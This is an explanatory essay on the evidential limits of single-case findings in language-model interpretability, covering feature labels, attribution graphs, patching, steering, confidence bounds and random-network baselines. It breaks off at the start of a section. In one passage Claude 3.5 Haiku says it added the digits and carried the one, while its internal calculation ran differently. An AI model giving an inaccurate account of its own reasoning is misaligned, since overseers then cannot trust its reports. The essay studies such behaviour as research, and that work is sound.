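# Qualitative case findings in neural-network interpretability: what they can support and what replication requires

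## What is a case finding, and what claims are built on it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of the best-known work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, consists of close readings of single cases. A researcher examines the numbers the network computed while processing one prompt or conversation, and reports that some part of the network did something recognisable, such as representing Texas or selecting a rhyme before the model wrote the line. A case finding is a qualitative result of this kind, drawn from one conversation, transcript or prompt, usually without a statistical test.

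How much a case finding can support depends on the claim. People use case findings to support at least four different claims, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what is inside a language model and of the tools researchers use to study it.

### Activations and components

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a tool that shows newcomers the inside of such models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list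 at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Anyone with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult.

Here, a component is any part of a network that someone makes a claim about. The smallest is the neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both are part of the network's design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that both tend to respond to several unrelated things. One popular explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

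Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a pattern across many neurons, that they take to represent a concept. They find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carry out a behaviour together.

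### The tools

The simplest way to get a case finding is to read feature labels on a transcript. A person or another language model looks at the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. The researcher then runs the SAE over a conversation of interest and looks up the labels of the active features. Someone has to choose which activations to discuss, because there are so many. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal lab notes, reports that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax and other uninteresting things.

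An attribution graph maps how features influence one another on the way to an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features, then traced which features promoted which others on a single prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin". Since the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimated that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

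*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After the user copies in a layer-20 activation from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris".

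Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *w* is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, the researcher substitutes

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *w*

and watches whether the output changes as the feature's label would predict. A positive *c* amplifies the feature and a negative *c* suppresses it.

The newest tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns an activation into a written description and another rebuilds the activation from that description. Non-specialists can read the descriptions, but they can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one explanation that quoted words about a white jacket from a text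 that did not contain them. A false statement of this kind is called a confabulation.

Labels and written explanations are based only on observing the model, whereas patching and steering intervene on it. Attribution graphs start as a kind of observation and need an intervention to support them.

Non-experts can produce case findings. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues taught thirteen philosophy graduate students an observational technique that shows which word each layer's activations are closest to. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in a prompt of their own. One wrote a list that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one ranked "co" first, presumably for "copilot". The result is suggestive about gender stereotypes, but the student was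 "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", and that caution seems right.

### One invented conversation, four claims

The following example is invented. Someone asks a chatbot why a short program prints the same number ten times, and apologises for the basic question. The chatbot starts to explain variable scope in technical terms, then stops and explains it again with an analogy about labelled boxes. A researcher runs an SAE over the conversation and finds that a feature labelled "user is a beginner" is strongly active just before the chatbot switches to the analogy.

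*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype that displays a chatbot's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If the user sets the gender to "male", the chatbot regenerates its answer to match.

Here are four things the researcher might go on to assert.

| Claim | In the invented example | What would make it false |
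|---|---|---|
| Single-case | In this conversation, the feature made the model simplify its answer. | The feature was not active, or the model would have simplified without it. |
| Existence | In at least one conversation, this feature makes this model simplify. | There is no such conversation. |
| General-role | Across beginners' programming questions to this model, the feature usually makes it simplify. | Across those questions, suppressing the feature usually leaves the answers as they were. |
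| Cross-model | Other chat models of a stated kind have a component with the same role. | Models of that kind have no such component. |

If the single-case claim is true, the existence claim follows. This is the strength of a good case finding, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own examples as "existence proofs". But an existence claim is weak, since it would hold even if the feature played that role in only one conversation out of a million. It is also very hard to refute, because showing that the researcher misread this conversation doesn't rule out the feature playing that role in another.

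A general-role claim, such as "this is the beginner feature," cannot be tested until someone specifies which inputs it covers and how many exceptions it allows. Even a true general-role claim does not establish what happened in a particular case. The feature might usually drive simplification but have been inactive in a case where the model simplified because the user had earlier asked for plain language.

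The cross-model claim is also difficult because it requires defining what counts as the same component in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head number one to do the same job in two models. Trott proposes, as a minimal standard, that the two components perform the same function, regardless of their positions.

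Published work does not always distinguish between these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They scored the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use out of habit, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results. But Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes many of the field's leading practitioners, also say that researchers commonly confuse hypotheses with conclusions.

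### Accuracy, cause and generality

Three separate questions arise about any case finding, and objections to one often get an answer to another.

The first is whether the observation is accurate, meaning that the feature was active at that point and its label describes what it responds to. Checking the activity is simple arithmetic once the SAE exists, although the SAE only approximates the model. The label is more doubtful. A feature that responds to apologies would also have been active in the invented conversation, and someone who had seen only a few of its top passages might well have labelled it "user is a beginner". Even a label that fits the passages can be a poor guide to what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model whose top passages pointed to disclaimers about being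 an AI. Steering against it at moderate strength replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, which the label gave no reason to expect.

Showing that a component was active does not show that it caused the behaviour. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example. Asked for the colour of grass, a Claude model answers "Green", and two features are active on the same token. Both look like features for green, since their top passages are similar and so are the words they promote. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other does not change it, so it would be wrong to report the second feature as the reason for the answer. When the question was the hexadecimal code for green, however, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

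In the invented case, the corresponding experiment is to suppress the beginner feature and generate the reply again. If the new reply still uses the boxes, the single-case claim may be false even if the feature's label is correct.

A finding from a single conversation may not generalise, because the result can depend on which hint and which model the researcher chose. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied something close to the invented example: models that change their film recommendations when a conversation contains hints about the user's race, gender or age. They tested nine kinds of hint on five models, comparing 50 pairs of conversations for each kind, with and without the hints. Seven of the nine kinds shifted the recommendations significantly on Llama-3-8B, but only four did on Qwen3-8B. Hints that the user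 was Black, or a child, had an effect on all five models, and hints that the user was white had an effect on none. Where the effect was strong, its size correlated with the size of a difference in the model's activations, with correlations as high as 0.87.

A statistical test over conversations addresses mainly this last question. If the researcher collects 200 more conversations and finds that the beginner feature is reliably more active before simpler answers, the association is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample. But a feature for apologies would pass the same test if beginners apologise more than experts do. So would a feature that registers the user's level but has no influence on the reply, since the same clues in the text could affect the feature and the answer separately. A test can support a causal claim if each data point is itself an intervention. The interventions then provide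 the causal evidence, and the statistics show how widely the effect holds. Yan and colleagues intervened on three of their models by removing the direction associated with a hint while the model was generating its reply, and found that this could suppress the hint's influence.

The objection "this is only one conversation" is therefore serious against a general-role claim but weak against a single-case claim. A single-case claim needs an intervention on that conversation, with the reply regenerated several times if the model picks its words partly at random. The claim is narrow but not easy, because it belongs at the top of the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use to rank claims. The ladder comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and at the top statements about what would have happened on one particular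 input had something been different.

### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

Exploratory work finds a hypothesis in data, and confirmatory work tests it on data not used to find it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposes that language-technology researchers register their plans in advance, and it treats any pattern found during exploration as material for a later study. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting exploratory work as confirmatory leads to overconfidence in the result. A researcher who scans thousands of active features and stops at the one whose label fits the reply is exploring, even if the fit is striking.

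*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects to the distinction on the grounds that, if "confirmatory" simply means "preregistered", it is circular to say that preregistration makes results credible by marking them as confirmatory. That seems right, and it is a reason to define the terms by how the data are used, as above. The test is whether the conversation that suggested the hypothesis is also the only evidence for it.

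A study of one case can contain a real test. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions, so the results could have proved them wrong. But they chose cases they found interesting, and they call the collection a biased sample. The test therefore provides evidence about what happened in each case, but hardly any about how often it happens.

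In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend giving exploration a central place. A mature science can test hypotheses against each other because it knows which ones to consider. A physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and careful testing of the listed options would not have revealed the right one. They think interpretability is in a similar position, with even the notion of a feature still debated. This is a good argument for reading individual cases closely, but it does not show that a hypothesis found this way can go untested, and Olah and Jermyn do not say that it can.

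How much testing a finding needs also depends on what the researcher wanted to know. Idiographic research describes an individual, and nomothetic research looks for general laws. Trott applies the pair to interpretability and argues that the field is mostly nomothetic in its aims: people study GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in order to learn about language models. What they actually examine is a model instance, one network with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, and nobody has worked out what a representative sample of these would look like. (Trott's own experiment compares networks that differ in their random starting point.)

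Trott treats models as the individuals. Case findings involve two kinds of individual, the conversation and the model, and a claim can be general about one and particular about the other. A general-role claim, for example, generalizes across conversations but describes only one model. A developer who wants to know why its chatbot gave one customer a strange answer has an idiographic aim with respect to both, so a well-tested single-case claim is enough. To decide whether that chatbot is fit for release, the developer needs a general-role claim, but it doesn't need to know whether the claim holds for other companies' models. Someone writing about how language models represent their users needs a cross-model claim, for which one conversation with one chatbot gives a sample size of one for both conversations and models.

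## What can one conversation establish on its own?

One conversation can establish that something happens, which refutes any claim that it never does. It can also establish a claim about that single case. Neither claim requires a statistical test.

### Existence claims and counterexamples

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers of the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a case in which the researchers refuted their own guess. They set out to show that the model wrote rhyming couplets word by word without planning ahead, and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed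 the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

If the model did plan a rhyme in this case, the claim "this model never plans its rhymes" is false, however many other poems it improvises. The claim "this model usually improvises" could still be true. In the full report of the study, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They cannot tell whether the model improvised the others or their tools missed the plan, so we can't conclude that the model always plans, either.

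One conversation can refute a general claim, but the refutation is only as secure as the interpretation of that conversation. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got the answer. It said it had added the ones and carried the 1. Their graph of the calculation instead has one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. If the graph is accurate, this exchange refutes the claim that the model always describes its own arithmetic correctly. Someone who distrusts the graph can still hold that claim.

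Existence claims hold under conditions that undermine most other inferences. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) considers commercial models that outsiders can use only by typing text and reading the reply. The provider may change such a model without notice, surround it with hidden instructions and filters, and eventually withdraw it. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that these systems are generally unsuitable for evaluating or comparing models, but that a result from one can still serve as an existence proof. They add that a single demonstration of harmful behaviour can matter in practice.

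That applies to behaviour, which anyone can see in a transcript. Establishing a claim about a component requires access to the model's activations, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider supplies them. Outsiders therefore have to take the existence proofs about Claude 3.5 Haiku largely on trust.

### The effect of a component on one input

Someone who has a language model's weights can run the same conversation twice, changing only one component, and see how that change affects the output. Medical researchers can't do this with a single patient, who cannot both take a drug and not take it, so they compare groups instead.

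Let *x* be the conversation, *a* the activation the component had in it, and *a*′ the value the researcher puts in its place. Let *F* be some measure of the output, such as the probability that the next word is "Austin". The component's effect is then

*E*(*x*, *a*′) = *F*(*x*, *a*) − *F*(*x*, *a*′)

The researcher can compute both terms, so the effect has a definite value for this conversation and this replacement. There is nothing to estimate and so nothing for a significance test to do. (Hardware and software can shift a model's outputs slightly, so the researcher has to keep those the same too.)

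Longer replies involve some estimation because models usually pick their words partly at random. For the rhyming poem, Lindsey and colleagues drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how likely each final word was. That gives a fairly precise figure, but for only one poem.

The effect also depends on what replaces the feature's value. "Suppressing" a feature can mean setting it to zero, setting it to its average over other texts, or pushing it below zero, and these can give different results. Lindsey and colleagues clamp features to a negative multiple of their original value. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, with the synonym features set to six times their natural strength. The answer changed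 only at about four times natural strength, so a swap at natural strength would apparently have left it unchanged. "The antonym features caused the answer" is therefore a claim about a particular replacement at a particular strength.

The formula gives no information about what *E* will be for a different *x*. Later layers combine the component's output with everything else the model has computed from the text, so the same component can push the output in different directions in different conversations. Attribution graphs are also specific to a prompt by construction. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method, describes them as graphs of the model's computation on particular prompts, and the substitute model behind each graph includes corrections that apply only to that prompt.

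To learn about other inputs, the researcher has to repeat the intervention on them. A Stanford AI Lab post about causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a simple causal model explains a network, uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. To test whether a component holds the sum of the first two, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites the component with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the component does hold that sum, its value is now 9 and the output changes from 6 to 12. One such success is a single-case result. To support a claim about the component's general role, the researcher needs the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of successes over many pairs of inputs.

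### What one success says about the rate

Suppose an intervention works in a share *p* of all conversations of some stated kind, and a researcher tries it on *n* of them drawn at random. The chance that it works every time is *p*ⁿ. If it does work every time, the researcher can exclude, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced this result less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that remains is

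*L* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

In *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023) give this as the exact lower bound and look for better approximations than the usual 1 − 3/*n*.

| Result in randomly drawn conversations | Rates it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1 success out of 1 | below 5% |
| 5 out of 5 | below about 55% |
| 10 out of 10 | below about 74% |
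| 20 out of 20 | below about 86% |
| 59 out of 59 | below 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | below 99% |

One success is compatible with an intervention that fails 19 times in 20. Even one failure weakens the evidence, since 19 successes in 20 trials rule out only success rates below about 78%.

The same reasoning applies when a researcher looks for something and does not find it. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) describe the standard shortcut that if something never happens in *n* trials, its rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. A researcher who reads 300 random conversations and never sees a feature active therefore cannot rule out that it is active in 1% of conversations, which would be a lot of conversations for a popular chatbot.

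An anatomist who dissects one frog learns a good deal about frogs because the anatomist already knows that frogs are much alike inside. Someone with equally good reasons to think that a component works the same way across conversations can claim more from one case than these bounds allow, but should state those reasons. Merely assuming at the start that every rate is equally likely does not help much, since it raises the bound for a single success from 5% to about 22%.

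The bigger problem is that the table assumes a random draw, whereas researchers usually pick a conversation because it shows something interesting. Suppose an effect occurs in one conversation in a thousand. A researcher who searches 5,000 conversations has a better than 99% chance of finding an example, and that example will look the same as one of an effect that occurs in every conversation. A conversation chosen because it showed the effect therefore establishes only that the rate is above zero. Readers learn more if the researcher also reports the search. For example, if the first example turned up after 400 random conversations, they know that the effect is not common.

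For the poems, Lindsey and colleagues went beyond chosen cases and took a random sample of 25. They injected features for "rabbit" and "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the figure depends a little on how the lines were scored. This is decent evidence that researchers can impose a plan on most poems, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans on its own.

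### The defence of qualitative research

Olah and Jermyn's March 2024 defence of qualitative work starts from the point that counting successes doesn't help if the researcher is counting the wrong thing. A summary statistic reduces a large and complicated set of observations to one number, and very different observations can give the same number. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. On a plot, one is a noisy straight line, another is a smooth curve, and in a third a single stray point produces all of the correlation. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that define a metric, present it as a proxy for some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. The error bars make such work look rigorous, but they don't show whether the metric tracks the property at all.

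Researchers at Anthropic give an example from their own team's work. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) involves a penalty that keeps the number of active features low, but the usual penalty also makes the activations smaller than they should be. In February 2024 Anthropic described an alternative penalty based on the function tanh, which levels off and so does not shrink strongly active features. The new SAEs did better on both of the team's summary measures, the number of active features and the model's performance when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than a tenth of the data. The team put the method aside.

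In June 2024, too late for the essay to cover it, Anthropic compared two other new kinds of SAE with the standard kind. Researchers scored 100 features by hand without knowing which SAE each had come from. They found no discernible difference in quality, even though the new kinds also had more features that were active very often, and concluded that the tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought". By January 2025, the training setup that Anthropic recommended to other groups as a starting point included a tanh penalty. Much else in the setup had changed, so the first judgment may still have been right about the SAEs it concerned. I would not read the episode as a plain win for qualitative inspection, because reading the features corrected the metrics, but a later blind reading with a scoring sheet cast doubt on that first reading.

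Olah and Jermyn's other main argument is that interpretability researchers do not yet know which hypotheses to test, and the rhyming poem case supports it well. The researchers expected to find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word. A test based on that idea would have measured what happened at the last word, but the planning happened at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, so exploring without a hypothesis takes little time once the tools exist. They also think they would not have guessed many of the mechanisms in advance, but they call this a subjective judgement because they had not written down predictions.

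### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers can tell a real qualitative finding from an imagined one without a significance test by looking for what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the instrument, and must come from the thing under study. Their historical example is Robert Hooke, who in 1665 published drawings of cells he had seen through an early microscope. A bad lens can produce a flare, but not rows of little compartments. Their example from neural networks is the weights, or learned connection strengths, between curve-detecting neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, which form a pattern too intricate to be random.

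Olah and Jermyn add that cherry-picking doesn't invalidate findings like these. Hooke's cells would have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and never mentioned them. This is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the arithmetic, because the claim is only that something exists, not that anyone has understood it. Olah and Jermyn allow that people could argue about how to interpret the curve-detector weights. Hooke was looking at the walls of dead cells in cork, and biologists took more than a century and a half to conclude that all living things consist of cells.

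The idea is harder to apply to a conversation. A network's weights are the same whatever input it is processing, so the pattern in the curve detectors cannot have come from the input. Activations depend on both the network and the text, so a pattern in them may come from the text's own structure. Olah and Jermyn raise this problem with saliency maps, which are images meant to highlight what a network is responding to. Some look richly structured mainly because they reproduce the original picture.

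One way to apply their test is to ask whether a finding contains information that neither the text nor the researcher put there. The "user is a beginner" feature in the invented conversation fails because the idea was already in the text, where the user apologised for asking a basic question, and whoever wrote the label supplied the words. With thousands of active features to choose from, it is unsurprising that one has a label that fits the story. A feature that rose and fell with the user's confusion would look more impressive but have the same weakness, because the confusion is in the text too.

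The evidence for the rabbit features is stronger because of the interventions. The features' activity alone could be a response to the word "carrot" in the first line. But the prompt was the same each time, and steering changed the last word only when the researchers applied it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line so that they led up to "habit", which would not happen if the features were only responding to "carrot".

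I think the Texas experiment is better still. The prompt mentioned Dallas, the researchers put in California features, and the model answered "Sacramento", which was in neither the prompt nor the features' label. If the model had only stopped answering "Austin", the result would have meant little, because almost any damage to a network can spoil an answer. One weakness is that the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland whose answer is also "Sacramento", so those features may have carried part of the answer. Taking them from a text about California that has nothing to do with capitals would be a stricter test.

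### What happens without benchmarks

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, replied sympathetically to Olah and Jermyn's argument in 2026. He shares their worry that benchmarks encourage researchers to keep refining old ideas. But he began his career in linguistics, which he says still works in this exploratory way, and the experience has made him wary of the approach. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism, an approach to grammar, as a "program" in 1995, and linguists joke that it still has not become a theory after thirty years.

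Potts's deeper objection is that a field without benchmarks is hard for newcomers to enter. If an unfashionable idea does well on an accepted test, people will probably listen. Without one, he argues, researchers follow fashion, and popular groups get attention whatever they do.

Potts thinks this happened with SAEs. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a feature for it. He says this led the field to commit almost completely to SAEs for about ten months, even though nobody had compared the method with telling the model in the prompt to talk about the bridge. He and his colleagues later built a steering benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting beat SAEs. Other researchers have since argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Potts has a stake in the dispute because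 he helped develop a rival method, and he describes his complaint about Anthropic's influence as partly sour grapes.

Golden Gate Claude was a good existence proof that amplifying a feature can change what a model talks about. But a demonstration that includes no alternative, however striking, cannot establish whether SAEs steer a model better than other methods do. Nothing in Olah and Jermyn's essay contradicts this.

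The tanh episode shows the opposite danger, since a team that trusted its metrics would have adopted SAEs whose features it could hardly read. Potts suggests exploring freely and running benchmarks as well. AxBench took a few months and very little money, and he thinks Anthropic could afford to make a new benchmark every week as new ideas and problems came up. That would address much of Olah and Jermyn's worry about settling on fixed metrics too early, if someone kept reading the features.

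## How can a convincing case mislead?

Close reading can go wrong in several well-documented ways. A researcher can pick out a coincidence from a large number of examples, credit the network with a pattern that was already in the text, look at too narrow a range of text, or get the expected result from an intervention for the wrong reason. Each error has produced findings that looked convincing, and each has a check that usually takes less work than the original study.

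### Picking from a large pile

Anthropic estimates that a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, so some will seem to support any explanation by chance. Suppose a conversation activates 1,000 irrelevant features, and each has a 1% chance of seeming relevant. On average, ten will seem relevant. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. If a researcher writes up the most convincing of the ten, it will look just like a real finding.

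The standard remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each feature. To keep the chance of any accidental match below 5% across 1,000 features, each feature's own chance would have to be below 0.005%. But nobody knows each feature's actual chance, because whether a label "seems relevant" is a human judgement that depends on how vague the label is. A researcher could measure it by mixing in labels of features from an unrelated conversation and asking a reader who doesn't know which are which how many fit the story. If nine fit from the unrelated conversation and ten from the right one, the labels' apparent fit is little evidence for the story.

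The researcher has usually chosen the transcript as well. Researchers at Anthropic typically find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, then look for important features in them. This is a sensible way to find problems, but 20 such transcripts with 1,000 active features each would yield about 200 accidental matches. And if every transcript contains the bad behaviour, the researcher can't tell whether the feature is just as active when the model behaves well. Comparison transcripts help, and Anthropic used contrasting prompts for this purpose when it studied Claude Opus 4.6.

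Anthropic's June note also describes a way to reduce the number of feature activations to read, by training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. If *k* features are active at a time and the turn has *n* tokens, that leaves *k* activations to read instead of *n* × *k*. In one test, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95 (the correct answer is 88). The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% against 95% for ordinary features.

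With 50 active features instead of 1,000, the example above averages half an accidental match, with about a 40% chance of at least one. So turn-averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The judge also compared features with the text of the turn, so features that merely summarised the text would do well.

Critics within AI safety have long objected to how interpretability papers choose their examples. A well-known 2017 article on feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to activate a neuron strongly, opened with pictures that are easy to describe. Random pictures from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such images, tend to be much less clear. The critics accept clear examples as illustrations, but object when papers argue from one chosen example to the next without correcting for all the neurons and circuits they could have shown instead. The choice of task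 raises the same problem, since readers can't tell how many tasks the researchers tried first. Olah and Jermyn reply that a sufficiently intricate pattern is real however someone found it. This is right about intricate patterns, but it doesn't address labels that fit by chance.

Researchers with labelled data can formally correct for features that look relevant by luck. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched Pythia-70M, a very small open model, for features that carry information about whether a film review is positive. For each of the 512 most active features, Enkhbayar generated a decoy with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the verdicts, then trained a classifier on features and decoys together. If a feature has nothing to do with sentiment, the classifier should rely on the decoy more than the feature about half the time. The number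 of decoys that beat their features by a wide margin therefore gives an estimate of how many features beat their decoys by luck. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise, which doesn't follow. Many may be about something other than sentiment, and others may have failed because 4,096 sentences were too few. The guarantee also assumes that the features jointly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often zero. A feature that passes is associated with sentiment, but the model may not use it.

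### Patterns that come from the text or the tool

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for how many it tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this study. It uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain nothing relevant. For neural networks, the obvious test case is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Running the usual analysis on it gives a null baseline, the results the method produces when there is nothing to explain.

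The idea is older than language-model interpretability. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to saliency maps of photographs. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps regardless of the weights, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. With two other methods, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the map's signed values no longer correlated with the original ones. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, produced similar pictures.

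Later work has weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. In a picture of one bird on a plain background, any method has little to highlight except the bird. A null baseline is therefore informative only if a good method would give a different result on it.

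Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on SAEs, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a label based on the passages that activated the feature most, then used the label to judge which highlighted words activated it. On the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

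Features from a random network can be easy to label, probably in part because even a random network treats a given word consistently, so an SAE can find features that do little more than detect a word. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

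The trained and random networks did differ in how widely a feature's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, and stayed low in the random copies. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and the scores differed more in the smaller ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. But a feature labelled "Texas" that is active on the word "Texas" is weak evidence of anything the model has learned. The swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because a random network does not produce a right answer that a swap could change.

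*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the SAE instead. When researchers used the best five features to detect a concept, SAEs with frozen random parts trailed fully trained ones by only 3–8%. A good score on such a measure therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the random network into a routine significance test. The researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and counts the number, *k*, that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

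*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05. In one experiment, a simple classifier tried to read the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from the activations of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and of 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. Presumably the words themselves reveal the sentiment and enough of that survives a trip through random layers. (The later layers did show an upward trend, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.)

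Other findings pass the test. In Pythia-160m, a classifier can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. Much of that information is already in the model's starting vectors for the words, but predictions from the final layers are still clearly more accurate than those from the random networks.

The paper raises a deeper problem that no baseline can fix: rival explanations can fit the same experiments equally well. Imagine a network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other is switched off, so these experiments can't distinguish "A does it" from "B does it", and neither can a preference for simple explanations. Forcing either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both units matter. But in a large network,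 nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. In a case finding, therefore, a component may have taken part in a behaviour even if suppressing it changed nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, so it conflicts with Olah and Jermyn less than its title suggests. Researchers can read features for ideas without reporting a p-value, but if they report that a network has learned a concept, they should show that an untrained network hasn't.

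### A narrow sample of text

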